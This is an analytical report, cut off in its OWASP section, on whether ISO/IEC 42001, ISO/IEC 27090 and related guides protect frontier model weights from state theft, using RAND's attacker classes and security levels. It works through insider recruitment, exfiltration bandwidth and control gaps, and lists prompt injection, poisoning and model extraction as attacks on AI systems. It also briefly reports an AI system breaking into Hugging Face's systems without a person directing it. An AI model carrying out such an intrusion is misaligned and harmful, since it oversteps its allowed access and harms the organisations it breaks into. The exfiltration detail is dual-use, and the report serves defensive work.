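# Do general AI cybersecurity standards protect frontier model weights?

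## Model weights, their attackers and five questions to ask of a standard

Model weights are the numbers that an AI model learns in training. Anyone who copies the files that hold them can run the model without the developer's involvement. A frontier model, one of the most capable of its time, is expensive to train, which makes its weights a target for criminals, competitors and foreign intelligence services.

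Several bodies have written general security standards for organisations that build or use any kind of AI. ISO/IEC 42001 and ISO/IEC 27090 come from the two main international standards organisations. The British government has a Code of Practice with a companion standard from ETSI, a European standards body. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry association, publishes an AI Controls Matrix. Whether these standards would protect a frontier developer's weights from theft by a state depends on what the state would gain, how capable it is, and what a standard can oblige a company to do.

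### What a thief gains

RAND (2024), an American non-profit research organisation, interviewed 32 experts from government, the security industry and frontier AI companies for the most detailed public study of the problem. The first of its two reasons for singling out weights is their value. Training a model takes computing power, data and years of algorithmic improvement, and RAND cites reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. A thief who takes the finished file avoids all of that, and can then run the model for less than half a cent per thousand tokens (the word fragments that a language model processes), by RAND's 2024 estimate. The thief also needs the model's architecture, the structure that the weights fit into, but might be able to infer it from the weights.

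The other reason is that weights are easier to guard than most of what a developer knows. An engineer can memorize an architecture but not weights that run to terabytes, and most people who work with a model never need to read the weights file. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), which extends RAND's work to the techniques and know-how behind a model, draws the same contrast. Know-how spreads through code, documents and conversation, whereas a developer can keep weights on a few servers and monitor them.

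A stolen copy also escapes the developer's safeguards, and the developer cannot recall it. Some safeguards run on the developer's servers, such as filters that screen questions and answers, monitoring for suspicious accounts, and user bans, so they do not apply to a stolen copy. Others, such as training to refuse dangerous requests, are part of the weights. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda for the field, observes that many limits on content and use are built into the weights in this way. But a thief with the file can retrain the model until it stops refusing, with nobody monitoring the attempts. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in the *International AI Safety Report*, likewise warn that a stolen copy may lack every mitigation its developer had applied.

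### Weight theft and model extraction

Weight theft means copying a model's files. In model extraction, the attacker instead sends the model a very large number of questions through its ordinary interface and trains an imitation on the answers. The attacker never accesses the original files and ends up with a different model, which may be weaker. In September 2026, the NSA, the FBI and the US civilian cybersecurity agency, CISA, warned that six China-based AI firms had extracted capabilities from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok in this way, according to eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026). The agencies called this distillation, a common name for training one model on the answers of another.

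Defences against extraction barely overlap with defences against theft of the weight files. To counter extraction, a developer limits queries, checks who its customers are and looks for unusual patterns of questions. None of these measures hinders an administrator who can log in to the storage servers and copy the weights. A standard's clause on "model theft" may cover only extraction through queries, so a developer could satisfy it while leaving the files poorly guarded.

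RAND counted both extraction and distillation among the routes to a model, and in 2024 its experts rated both as hard. They gave even a top-priority state operation only about an even chance of succeeding with either. RAND marked both ratings as liable to change very rapidly. Distillation by six firms at industrial scale suggests that the distillation rating, at least, is out of date.

### Known cases

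According to Bengio and colleagues, no theft of a frontier model's weights had been confirmed and publicly documented as of December 2025. But RAND counts at least one irreversible leak, and arguably two, of a model that was among the best of its time, citing press reports about a Meta model in 2023 and a Mistral model in 2024.

No confirmed weight theft seems to have become public in 2026 either. The closest incident was in July. CBS News' *OpenAI says its technology, on its own, carried out "unprecedented" hack* reported that OpenAI's technology broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, without a person directing it. The breach was serious, but no frontier weights are known to have been stolen.

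The lack of recorded thefts is weak evidence that model weights are safe. A developer whose weights are copied still has the originals and may not notice the theft. According to RAND, most persistent, well-funded intruders go undiscovered for years, and many of the national security experts it interviewed said that the vast majority of the top-level state attacks they know about never become public.

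### RAND's attackers, routes and levels

RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights* sorts attackers into five classes of operational capacity, OC1 to OC5, and defines a security level, SL1 to SL5, for defending against each. The report's definitions, given below, describe a single operation, so one state can appear in several classes depending on how much it cares about the target.

| Class | Who | People and time | Budget | Starting position | Matching level |
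|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | Amateurs | One person with some expertise, several days | Up to $1,000 | No infrastructure, no access | SL1 |
| OC2 | Professionals looking for easy targets | One capable person, several weeks | Up to $10,000 | Own tools, no access | SL2 |
| OC3 | Crime syndicates and insiders | Ten experienced people, several months | Up to $1 million | Major attack infrastructure but no access; an insider has fewer resources and significant access | SL3 |
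| OC4 | Leading state groups on standard operations | 100 people of mixed skills, a year | Up to $10 million | Vast infrastructure, legal cover, interception of communications | SL4 |
| OC5 | The most capable states on top priorities | 1,000 people with skills years ahead of public knowledge, several years | Up to $1 billion | Access built up over decades | SL5 |

OC4 is less exotic than it looks. By RAND's definition the top cyber powers can each mount more than 100 such operations a year.

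RAND derived the levels from the classes of attacker. It listed 38 routes to the weights in nine categories. Many are familiar to security teams, such as unpatched software, stolen passwords and compromised suppliers. Others do not involve computing, such as bribery, extortion, placing a candidate in a job and an armed break-in. The experts then rated how likely one operation of each class would be to succeed by each route against an average technology company with only basic security, on a scale from 1 (a chance of up to 20 percent) to 5 (above 80 percent). An operation counts as a success if it makes real progress towards the weights, even if it does not obtain them. RAND assigned each defence to the lowest level whose attacker scored above 1 on the route it defends against, then adjusted the resulting lists in further rounds with the experts.

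The scores show where state attackers differ from everyone else. Exploiting unpatched software scores 3 for an amateur and 5 for a state. Bribery scores 1 for OC1 and OC2, 4 for OC3 and OC4, and 5 for OC5. A ready stock of zero-days, flaws that the software's maker does not yet know about, scores 2 for a crime syndicate and 4 for an ordinary state operation. In RAND's table, nine routes (eight according to the accompanying text), including planted job candidates and signals that leak from hardware, score 1 for every class up to OC3 and higher only for states. A company that has only defended itself against criminals may have no measures against these routes.

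The measures change in kind as the levels rise. At SL2, the weights are stored only on servers and the encryption keys in a dedicated system. At SL3, staff access the weights through a software interface designed to make copying hard, and sensitive access needs approval from more than one person. At SL4, critical protections rely on hardware rather than software. The hardware limits how fast data can leave, and confidential computing, which shields data inside the processor, protects the weights while they are in use. SL5 puts the weights on a completely isolated network, apart from production use. The number of independent security layers rises from two at SL3 to four at SL4 and eight at SL5. RAND judged in 2024 that nobody could yet achieve SL5 and that doing so would probably take help from the national security community. A draft standard for SL5, built on a general control catalogue,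 has since appeared.

RAND evidently thought general standards worth having but nowhere near sufficient. Its list for SL3 includes NIST SP 800-171, a US government standard for protecting sensitive information on contractors' systems, and its list for SL4 includes the "High" requirements of FedRAMP, the US programme for approving cloud services, but each is only one entry among dozens.

The experts largely agreed on SL1 and SL2. They disagreed most about the upper levels, so it is fair to ask how far those can be trusted. Opinions on SL4 and SL5 ranged from the view that the SL3 measures would stop any attacker to the view that no system could seriously hinder an OC5 operation. Some experts also held that weights cannot be secure unless the number of people with access falls to the low tens, while others thought such a cut unnecessary or unworkable.

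RAND warns that its benchmarks for the levels are "neither a complete standard nor a compliance regime" and should inform a security team's decisions rather than replace them. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues give the same warning about their own levels. RAND's report comes with no certificate for SL3, so a company that declares itself at SL3 is relying on its own interpretation of the benchmarks.

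Companies rely on the report anyway. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), which grades developers' safety policies, quotes one developer's promise to adopt measures based on RAND's recommendations if its models prove proficient in certain dangerous areas. The measures are meant to make theft extremely difficult for non-state attackers and "eventually" for states. The graders gave the policy no credit for quantitative security thresholds because it had none.

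### What an auditor checks

Standards differ in what an auditor examines. A management system standard requires an organisation to run a process in which it defines its scope, assesses its risks, chooses measures, keeps records and reviews the results. The auditor samples the records, talks to staff and certifies that the process works as described, not that the servers are hard to break into. A guidance standard gives advice but sets no requirements, so an auditor cannot certify an organisation against it. A baseline is a minimum set of measures for every organisation in scope, and an assessor looks for evidence of each. A control catalogue is a much longer list of individual measures, called controls, from which an organisation, a customer or a regulator selects. The assessor tests only the selected controls, so the assessment depends heavily on who selected them. Sometimes the selection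 comes from an overlay, a further document that adds to the catalogue's controls, or tightens them, for a special purpose.

RAND describes a trade-off between these forms. General frameworks such as the NIST Cybersecurity Framework, a widely used American guide, have moved away from fixed levels and let each organisation define its own needs. That suits a company whose failures hurt mainly itself, but two companies can follow the same framework in good faith and reach very different ideas of what robust security requires. Narrower standards, such as those for industrial control systems or cryptographic modules, can be prescriptive because the systems they cover resemble one another. However, a company following a prescriptive standard may attend to the list and overlook its own weak points.

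### Five questions

RAND's method suggests what to look for in a general standard if the concern is a state after the weights.

1. Does it name weights as an asset to protect from theft? Auditors work from the assets in scope. If weights appear only under "data" or "models", or only in connection with extraction, a developer can pass without anyone having looked at the files.

2. Does it say which attacker must be stopped? A requirement that does so is attacker-calibrated. "Appropriate" protection against bribery means very little if the worst expected attacker is a lone hacker, and a great deal if it is an intelligence service.

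3. Do its demands rise in levels? Few organisations need eight security layers, and a standard that imposed them on everybody would find no users. A single level for all will tend to settle near what the ordinary organisation can afford.

4. Does it require measures specific to weight theft? Patching and strong passwords are necessary, but RAND stresses that extra effort against one category of attack does not make up for a gap in another. Examples of specific measures are a copy-resistant interface, a cap on outgoing data and a register of every copy.

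5. Does anyone test the result by attacking it? Paperwork will not reveal a forgotten copy on a research server. RAND's SL3 includes an elite outside team with substantial funding that also plays the part of an insider, and SL4 adds repeated attempts to get the weights out.

RAND's levels do well on all five questions as a description of good practice, but they include no means of making a company comply or of checking that it has. General standards often include both, which is the main reason to ask whether they could take on the rest.

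### A test case

A hypothetical developer illustrates the questions. It stores a one-terabyte model in two data centres, 200 of its staff can access the weights, and a state has recruited one of them. *AI Emergency Preparedness* (2024), a study of the US government's readiness for AI-related threats, includes a similar scenario in which a state steals a powerful model's weights from an American developer.

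It is reasonable to assume that an attacker can recruit an employee. RAND's experts estimated that an ordinary state operation has a 60 to 80 percent chance of succeeding with bribery against a company with basic security. The risk also grows with the number of employees. Suppose, for illustration, that each employee independently has a one percent chance of giving in. The chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 87 percent, among 200 people and about 18 percent among 20.

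Much ordinary security does nothing against this person, who has a valid account and has passed the training. Encrypted storage does not help either if the account can read the decrypted file. RAND leaves insiders out of SL2 altogether. SL3 covers a disgruntled employee acting alone, but this person can get tools and undisclosed software flaws from a state, so the case is SL4 or above.

Some measures would make the theft harder. A terabyte is eight trillion bits, so copying it over a one-gigabit-per-second connection takes a little more than two hours. Hardware that capped the outflow at one megabit per second would stretch that to about three months and give the monitoring team time to notice. The cap would still let out some 20,000 words of text a second, but a large commercial service sends far more than that, which helps to explain why RAND's experts argued heatedly over whether such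 limits are practical. A network cap is also useless if the recruit can plug in a portable drive, so SL4 bans devices near the servers. Requiring a second person to approve any access to the files would force the state to recruit two people. All of these measures have to hold in both data centres, because the thief needs only one copy and will choose the weaker site.

A general standard helps this developer to the extent that complying with it forces such measures. If the developer could meet every requirement and the recruit could still leave with the file, the certificate does not protect against this attacker.

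## ISO/IEC 42001: certifying how a company manages AI

ISO/IEC 42001 is a management system standard for organisations of any size that develop, provide or use AI. Readers normally have to buy the text, published as ISO/IEC's *Information technology* (2023). The clause and control numbers below follow the Bureau of Indian Standards' *Information Technology — Artificial Intelligence — Management System* (2024), an identical edition with all the annexes. In March 2026 CEN, a European standards body, approved ISO/IEC's text unchanged as a European standard.

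ISO/IEC 42001 is mainly about "responsible AI". Annex C lists eleven objectives a company might pursue, including fairness, environmental impact, transparency and the quality of training data. Security is also on the list, with one sentence describing it.

### The management clauses

Clauses 4 to 10 contain the core requirements. The company identifies the issues and outside parties that affect its AI work and decides which activities the management system will cover (clause 4). Top management adopts an AI policy and assigns responsibilities (clause 5). The company assesses its risks and plans how to treat them (clause 6), provides competent staff and keeps records (clause 7), and carries out the plans (clause 8). It measures the results, audits itself and reports to top management (clause 9), and corrects failures (clause 10).

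Under clause 4.3, the company decides what its management system covers. A developer could include only the products it sells and leave out the research cluster where it trains its models. An auditor would then have no reason to examine the cluster, even if it held a full copy of the weights.

Only one of these clauses, 7.5.3, mentions protecting confidentiality, and it applies to the management system's own documents, such as policies, risk assessments and audit records. The clauses therefore don't explicitly require the developer to keep the model's files confidential.

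### From a risk to a list of controls

Any protection against theft would have to come from the risk process in clause 6. The company first sets criteria to separate acceptable from unacceptable risks. It identifies the risks that affect its AI objectives and estimates the consequences of each for the company, individuals and society. It also estimates a realistic likelihood "where applicable". It then compares the results with its criteria and decides which risks to treat first.

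The company works out which controls it needs for those risks, then checks them against Annex A, a reference list of 38 controls, to make sure it hasn't missed any. If Annex A lacks a control it needs, the company has to find one elsewhere or design it.

The company records the outcome in a statement of applicability, which lists the necessary controls and gives a reason for each one included or left out. The company can leave out a control because the risk assessment did not show a need for it. Management then approves the treatment plan and accepts the remaining risk. The company has to make its controls available to interested parties only "as appropriate", so outsiders may never see the list.

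This process does not require a developer to consider a foreign intelligence service. Clause 6.1.4 does require a separate assessment of how the deployment, intended use and foreseeable misuse of a system could affect people and societies. A careful developer could treat the use of a stolen copy as foreseeable misuse. But the examples in the guidance are deepfakes, election misinformation and biased decisions, so another developer could reasonably read the clause as covering only what customers do with its product.

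### What Annex A covers

The 38 controls fall under nine headings.

| Heading | Controls | What the company does | Could it reach weights? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A.2 Policies | 3 | Writes an AI policy, aligns it with other policies and reviews it | Indirectly, if the policy refers to a security policy |
| A.3 Internal organisation | 2 | Assigns roles and opens a channel for concerns | Indirectly, if staff report careless handling of the files |
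| A.4 Resources | 5 | Documents the data, tools, computers and people behind a system | Yes, as an inventory |
| A.5 Impact assessment | 4 | Assesses effects on individuals and society | Only if the company counts theft as misuse |
| A.6 Life cycle | 9 | Documents design, testing, deployment, operation and logging | Yes, through the guidance |
| A.7 Data | 5 | Manages the quality, origin and preparation of data | Hardly; it concerns faulty or biased data |
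| A.8 Information for interested parties | 4 | Informs users and communicates incidents | Only after a theft |
| A.9 Use | 3 | Keeps use responsible and within the intended purpose | Hardly; it concerns misuse of the product |
| A.10 Third parties and customers | 3 | Divides responsibilities and checks suppliers | Yes, for cloud hosts and contractors |

None of the 38 controls contains the word "security." The resource controls (A.4) come closest to treating weights as an asset. Annex B, which gives guidance on each control, counts models among a company's "tooling resources" and suggests recording where its computing resources are located. A conscientious developer would then have a record of where its weights are stored, which it needs in order to protect them. But these controls require only documentation and do not limit who can open the files. The control on human resources covers expertise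 but not vetting.

The life-cycle guidance (A.6) mentions "model stealing" twice without defining it, once as a threat to consider in design and once as a threat to identify during operation. Both times it appears beside data poisoning, which corrupts a model's training data, and model inversion, which reconstructs training data from the model. Those are attacks on machine learning rather than on file servers, so a developer could easily take "model stealing" to mean extraction through queries. A company can also disregard the guidance without having to justify this in its statement of applicability.

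Other life-cycle controls are less useful against weight theft than they sound. The logging control (A.6.2.8) concerns events while the AI system is running, such as when someone used it and which outputs were abnormal. An administrator can copy the weights from storage without running the system, so these logs could miss the theft. The testing control (A.6.2.4) has guidance on error rates, reliability and effects on people, but none on attempts to break in.

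Under A.10.3, a developer needs a process to ensure that what it buys from suppliers fits its approach to responsible AI. The guidance recommends matching the requirements for each supplier to the risk. The control could cover a cloud company that stores the weights, if the developer counts the security of the weights as part of responsible AI.

NIST, the US standards institute, compared its AI risk framework with the final draft of ISO/IEC 42001, and the result supports this reading. One outcome in the NIST framework is that an organisation evaluates and documents the security and resilience of its AI system. NIST matched this outcome with seven entries in the draft, covering data management, roles, alignment with other policies, impact assessment, design documentation, and objectives for development and for use. None of the seven is a restriction on access or a security test.

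### The security content is in ISO/IEC 27001

A company that wants an ISO certificate for security needs ISO/IEC 27001, the general standard for information security management. Annex D of ISO/IEC 42001 recommends combining the two standards, which is easy because they share a clause structure. But Annex D is purely informative, so a company can decide that it doesn't need a security management system and obtain the AI certificate without the security one.

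ISO/IEC 27001 has its own Annex A, whose controls match RAND's routes to the weights much more closely. According to ISMS.online's *What is Annex A, and what has changed?*, a guide from a compliance software vendor, they include eight controls on people, covering personnel security and training, and 14 on physical security. Others cover matters such as issuing and managing passwords. Weights are information, so all these controls apply to them if the systems that hold them are in scope.

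However, ISO/IEC 27001 uses the same method. The company assesses its own risks, selects controls and justifies its selection in a statement of applicability. The standard has no classes of attacker and no grades. A brief check of a candidate's references and a months-long investigation by a security service both count as screening, and only the company's own risk assessment determines which one it needs.

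A company with both certificates may still have a gap where the two standards meet. In *Interplay of ISMS and AIMS in context of the EU AI Act*, Pötsch (2024) found that the ISO standards do not clearly define where the security system ends and the AI system begins. Pötsch compared IT-Grundschutz, a detailed German security catalogue compatible with ISO/IEC 27001, with an EU agency's framework for securing AI. Existing modules covered much of the infrastructure, such as cloud services and backups, but Pötsch proposed four new ones for AI governance, data, models and platforms. Although the paper is about complying with European law rather than preventing weight theft, Pötsch found that an established security catalogue did not adequately cover models.

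### How an auditor certifies a company

ISO writes standards but does not issue certificates. Accredited certification bodies issue them, according to AI Era's online reference page *ISO/IEC 42001*. The online guide *ISO/IEC 42001:2023* (2026) describes a three-year cycle in which the auditor conducts a two-stage initial audit, returns for a surveillance audit in each of the next two years, and then recertifies the company.

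Auditors gather evidence from interviews, system testing and document reviews, according to *Defining Your ISO/IEC 42001 Audit Scope* by the audit firm Sensiba. The Cloud Security Alliance says they assess a company mainly through its statement of applicability. If the statement includes no control against a bribed employee and gives a plausible reason for the omission, auditors have little to test on that point.

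Certification bodies state the limits of their work. On an ISO/IEC 27001 certificate that Google publishes, EY CertifyPoint (2024) says that because the assessment relies on samples, the certificate is "not meant to express any form of assurance on the performance" of the organisation. On a Google Cloud certificate for ISO 9001, the quality management standard, EY CertifyPoint (2026) restricts the certification to the assets, services and locations named on the back page. Anyone relying on an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate likewise needs to see its scope.

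### Which frontier developers hold the certificate

Anthropic (2025) announced on 13 January 2025 that it had obtained accredited certification for its AI management system. The Cloud Security Alliance's *STAR Registry Listing for Anthropic, PBC* (2025) has an entry for the certificate, created or renewed on 21 October 2025, but does not state the certificate's scope. A help page about Anthropic's commercial products, such as Claude for Work and its programming interface, lists the certificate alongside ISO/IEC 27001 and SOC 2, an auditor's report on a service provider's controls. These sources do not establish whether the certificate covers training clusters or the storage of unreleased models.

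OpenAI may well hold an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate, but the evidence is mixed and the scope is unknown. OpenAI's *Product compliance status* (2026), dated 28 July, shows which products fall under SOC 2, ISO/IEC 27001 and a related privacy standard, but has no column for ISO/IEC 42001. However, StackPosture, a third-party tracker, recorded in June 2026 that OpenAI's own page listed the certificate. OpenAI's ISO/IEC 27001 coverage is clearer. The July table has rows for products such as ChatGPT Enterprise, the API Platform and Codex, but none for the systems on which OpenAI trains models.

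Google and Microsoft also define the scope of their certifications by product. Google Cloud announced its certification in December 2024 (Manfra, 2024). Its compliance page, *ISO/IEC 42001*, lists Google Cloud Platform, Google Workspace and the Gemini app as covered, but does not mention Google DeepMind, which develops the Gemini models. Microsoft has certification for Security Copilot and for Azure AI Foundry Models, including the OpenAI models it offers on Azure. A separate Microsoft page lists Microsoft 365 Copilot and Copilot Chat.

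Scopes of this kind make sense for customers, who want to know that the service they are buying is well managed. They are less informative about the security of weights, because a copy can be worth stealing even if it isn't part of a product, and the most valuable copy may be an unreleased model on a research cluster.

### The security reviews of December 2026

On 4 December 2026 the Financial Times reported that security reviews had put OpenAI and Anthropic at or just below SL3, the RAND level meant to stop criminal groups but not state operations. The rating comes from two unnamed people familiar with the matter (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn*). It applies to the companies, not to particular models (EconoTimes, 2026, *Anthropic and OpenAI Systems Highly Vulnerable to Nation-State Hackers, FT Reports*).

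Brianna Rosen, a former National Security Council official who has studied security at OpenAI and Anthropic, told the Financial Times that the two companies "are not even fully at Rand SL-3", according to *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers* (Mehta, 2026). The article also reports that Anthropic acknowledged in its August risk report that its measures were insufficient against sophisticated insiders and against state hackers using advanced techniques. Earlier in 2026, *Closing the AI Security Gap*, from the security newsletter attacksurfaceai, also placed frontier companies at roughly SL3.

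By December 2026 Anthropic had been certified for almost two years. The auditors examined how the company manages AI, probably for its commercial services, whereas RAND's scale concerns every route to the weights, so the rating does not show that the auditors made a mistake. Outsiders also cannot check the rating. The reviews are unpublished, so it is unclear which systems the reviewers examined and how strictly they applied benchmarks that RAND never meant as a compliance regime. The comparison is even weaker for OpenAI because there is doubt about its certificate.

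Anthropic's own admission, even without the unnamed sources, supports a narrower conclusion, that a developer can hold a valid ISO/IEC 42001 certificate and still be exposed to theft by a state. It is unknown whether certification improved Anthropic's security at all, because there is no similar uncertified developer to compare it with.

The newsletter also describes a reported breach at Anthropic in April 2026, in which an unauthorised group of users reached the company's Mythos Preview model through access given to a contractor. Reaching a model is much less serious than copying its weights, and a lapse like this can happen under any standard. But Anthropic held the certificate at the time, and heading A.10 covers contractors.

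### Can a company simply choose stronger controls?

Supporters of a risk-based standard see its flexibility about controls as a strength. Google Cloud acknowledges that ISO/IEC 42001 "does not mandate specific AI controls" but values it as a framework for managing risk comprehensively and improving over time. A developer that takes the threat from states seriously can use it to protect weights. It can list weight theft as a risk, judge the harm to society unacceptable and conclude that the controls in Annex A are not enough. Clause 6.1.3 then requires it to identify the additional controls it needs, which it could take from RAND's SL4. Once these are in the statement of applicability, the developer has to implement them and monitor whether they work. An auditor checks every year, and the developer can lose its certificate if it breaks what began as a voluntary promise.

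That benefit depends on the developer's own estimates. Suppose a developer estimates a 1 percent chance that a state will steal its weights next year, and that the theft would cost the company $5 billion. Its expected loss is $50 million. Isolating the weights would cost $300 million a year in slower research, so on these figures the company would accept the risk. But ISO/IEC 42001 also requires it to assess the consequences for society. If it estimates those at $100 billion, the expected loss rises to $1.05 billion and isolation is worthwhile. If it then lowers its estimate of the likelihood to 0.1 percent, the expected loss falls to $105 million and isolation looks too expensive again.

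These figures are invented and assume that isolation would remove the risk, but they show how much the assessment depends on a likelihood that nobody can measure. An auditor could accept either of the last two assessments, since both follow the process and the standard gives no figure for how often states steal weights. A low estimate is easy to defend because no theft of frontier weights has been confirmed. According to Mehta, Rosen argues that companies would benefit from the government's classified threat assessments, which suggests that developers currently make this estimate without some of the best evidence.

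Companies also have an incentive to estimate the risk as low. Rosen suggests isolating systems from outside networks, tightening control of suppliers and restricting employees' access, all of which could slow a company's research. The company would bear that delay, while much of the harm from a theft would fall on others. Anne Neuberger, a former US deputy national security adviser, told the Financial Times that the companies "should frankly be required to do a lot more". ISO/IEC 42001 doesn't require this, because management can accept the remaining risk.

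Auditors do catch careless work. Matt Davies, product chief at the compliance software vendor SureCloud, says in the guide *ISO 42001 Annex A Controls* that his company regularly sees half of Annex A marked "not applicable" without evidence, and that auditors check this first. SureCloud sells help with such problems, so its account may be biased. Either way, auditors can spot a missing reason more easily than an overoptimistic one.

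### The test case

Suppose the hypothetical developer, which has two data centres and an employee recruited by a state, holds an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate and has done only what the standard requires. The answers to the five questions would then be as follows.

1. **Are weights a named asset?** No. Models appear in the guidance as one kind of resource to document, and "model stealing" appears there without a definition. The developer may have an inventory showing both data centres, or it may have left one outside the scope.

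2. **Which attacker must the developer stop?** None in particular. It can plan for a lone hacker if its risk assessment supports that.

3. **Do the demands rise in levels?** No. A company either conforms or does not, and the certificate looks the same for a frontier developer as for a small firm with a chatbot.

4. **Are there measures specific to weight theft?** None of the 38 controls restricts access to the files, caps outgoing data or requires a second person's approval. The developer can add all three, but it can also justify leaving them out.

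5. **Does anyone attack the system to test it?** The developer has to audit itself and monitor whether its controls work. It does not have to hire a team to try to steal the weights.

An ISO/IEC 27001 certificate would help somewhat. The developer would probably have screened the recruit before hiring, and might have reduced the number of people with access. But the recruit passed the screening and has a legitimate account. Unless the developer has chosen on its own to plan for an insider working for a state, the recruit can copy the file while both certificates remain valid.

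## ISO/IEC 27090: guidance on attacks against AI systems

ISO/IEC 27090 is almost entirely about attacks on AI systems, a subject ISO/IEC 42001 barely covers. ISO/IEC (2026) published the first edition on 14 October 2026. The committee responsible for it, SC 27, is also responsible for ISO/IEC 27001. The document covers only threats "specific to artificial intelligence (AI) systems". It applies to organisations of every type and size that develop or use AI, so it gives a frontier developer the same guidance as a charity that uses a chatbot.

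ISO/IEC 27090 is guidance, although the published version dropped that word from the draft's title (ISO/IEC, 2025). ISO's abstract describes it as guidance, and the document's objective is to identify "recommended measures", according to an announcement by ISO27001security, a website about ISO's security standards.

An auditor therefore cannot certify a company against ISO/IEC 27090. A developer can read its advice on model theft and ignore it without breaking any rule or having to justify the decision in writing. Under ISO/IEC 42001, the developer would at least have to explain in its statement of applicability why it left out a control from Annex A.

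Guidance can still gain force if a developer or customer chooses to include it in another document. If a developer certified to ISO/IEC 42001 adds one of the recommendations to its statement of applicability, the auditor can check whether the developer follows it. A customer could also write the recommendations into a contract.

### The threats it covers

ISO27001security's *ISO/IEC 27090*, a review of the published text, counts at least a dozen threats. Each gets about a page of advice on what the attack is, what damage it could do, and how to detect and mitigate it. The main ones are:

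- Poisoning: the attacker plants false examples in the training data, or alters the model itself, so that the finished model misbehaves.
- Evasion: the attacker crafts an input that makes a working model give a wrong answer, for example by adding words to a spam email so that the filter lets it through.
- Membership inference and model inversion: the attacker studies a model's answers to find out whether a particular record was in the training data, or to reconstruct the data.
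- Prompt injection: the attacker gives a language model instructions that its operator did not intend, either by typing them in or by hiding them in a document that the model later reads.
- Output injection: the model's answer contains malicious code, which runs when a browser or another program processes the answer.
- Model stealing: the attacker obtains the model, or a good enough imitation of it.

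The last threat combines two attacks that need different defences. CEN-CENELEC's *prEN 18282*, a draft European standard from May 2026, takes its definition of "model theft" from ISO's draft with small changes. Under this definition, the attacker can copy the model or enough of it, for example "through direct access" or by sending inputs and observing the outputs. The European draft lists "model extraction attack" and "model exfiltration" as synonyms.

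ISO/IEC 27090 was drafted with the copying of files in mind, which is doubtful for ISO/IEC 42001. But a developer could still record model theft as dealt with after only limiting queries.

### The OWASP AI Exchange

ISO sells the text of its standards, but OWASP's *AI Exchange*, a closely related 384-page open guide, is free. OWASP is a non-profit organisation for software security. According to its *0. AI Security Overview*, the Exchange contributed 70 pages to ISO/IEC 27090 and another 70 to prEN 18282. Rob van der Veer, who founded the Exchange in 2022, works on both standards and is a co-editor of the European one.

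The Exchange is good evidence of how people close to the standard think about model theft, but it is not the standard. ISO's catalogue lists the April 2025 draft at only 46 pages (ISO/IEC, 2025), so the committee probably condensed or dropped much of what OWASP sent. The controls described below are OWASP's, and ISO/IEC 27090 may word them differently or omit some.

### Attacks through the model and theft of its files

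OWASP sorts the threats into a matrix with 18 entries. Grouping the entries by where the attacker acts shows that few concern the theft of a model's files.

| Where the attacker acts | Entries | Threats |
|---|---|---|
| The model's inputs and outputs | 7 | Direct and indirect prompt injection, evasion, disclosure of training data, inversion and membership inference, model extraction, overloading the system |
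| The development environment | 4 | Poisoning of the data, poisoning of the model, leak of the data, **leak of the model** |
| The deployed model | 2 | Poisoning of the model, **leak of the model** |
| A supplier | 1 | Poisoned model |
| Any part of the IT system | 4 | Leak of users' inputs, malicious code in outputs, and two general entries for ordinary security threats |

Only the two entries in bold specifically cover taking the model from the developer's own systems. The gap in length is larger than the gap in the number of entries. OWASP spent 24 pages of an earlier edition on threats through use of the model, while the current entries on the two leaks run to a few paragraphs each, plus short descriptions of the controls.

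ISO/IEC 27090 seems to have a similar balance. If each threat gets about a page, and the page on model stealing covers both theft through queries and theft of model files, the main clauses have little room for file theft. Annex B, which covers AI-specific versions of conventional attacks, may contain more.

The balance makes sense for most readers. A company that uses somebody else's model over the internet has no weights to lose, but it still has to guard against prompt injection. OWASP also deliberately leaves conventional break-ins to other guides and tells readers to treat the Exchange as an extension of their existing security programme. Rewriting the rules on passwords and patching for AI would only create a second set that becomes inconsistent with the first over time.

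However, a company's existing security programme may not cover model weights. According to OWASP's *3. Development-time threats*, ISO/IEC 27001 can protect a development environment if the company adds model parameters to its list of assets. OWASP also considers the technical controls in its companion guide, ISO/IEC 27002, incomplete and rather abstract. A developer is better off following both the AI guidance and the general standard than either alone, but neither specifies how strong the protection of a frontier model has to be.

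### A leak during development

OWASP defines this leak as unauthorised access to a model's parameters, weights or architecture by stealing data from the development environment or a supplier. It lists insiders, compromised repositories and weak storage controls as ways this can happen. This entry is much closer to RAND's concern than anything in ISO/IEC 42001.

The main controls OWASP recommends include development security and supply chain management. Development security means bringing the model's parameters into the company's ordinary security system. The developer encrypts the files, screens its development staff, gives each person only the access the job requires, and monitors activity. Under supply chain management, the developer also checks the sources of its data, models and software.

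"Segregation" puts the parameters in a separate area that only the people who work with them directly can enter. Ordinary software companies guard the live system more closely because it holds the sensitive data, while programmers work with dummy data. An AI training environment holds the real data and the model, so the reasoning behind segregation applies well to frontier developers. OWASP notes that ISO/IEC 27002's control on separating development from production only partly covers this situation, and recommends further divisions within the development environment. A company that followed this advice would have to examine its research cluster, which the scope of an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate might leave out.

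"Confidential computing" is the strongest of these measures. The developer uses features of the computing environment to hide the parameters from its own engineers, even while the model is in use. RAND places this measure at SL4, the level meant to stop an ordinary state operation. But OWASP describes it in a single sentence that begins "If available and possible" and doesn't advise on which hardware to use or who should hold the keys. A developer would need far more detail to implement the measure, and the opening condition could easily let one dismiss it as impossible when it was only inconvenient.

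Other parts of the advice fit tampering better than theft. OWASP describes monitoring as a way to detect suspicious manipulation of data, for instance outside office hours. It also recommends integrity checks, which compare a file with a stored fingerprint to see whether the file has changed. Copying a file does not change it, so these checks would not detect theft. OWASP's descriptions of development security and segregation do not include a cap on outgoing data, a second person's approval for access to the files, or a register of every copy.

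### A leak in operation

A model's parameters have to be in the memory of the machines that serve it to customers. OWASP's *4. Runtime conventional security threats* covers attackers who break into the live system and steal the parameters from memory, from storage or in transit between machines. OWASP separates this from extraction through normal use, which it calls "model exfiltration". That name can be confusing because security teams commonly use "exfiltration" for carrying files out of a network.

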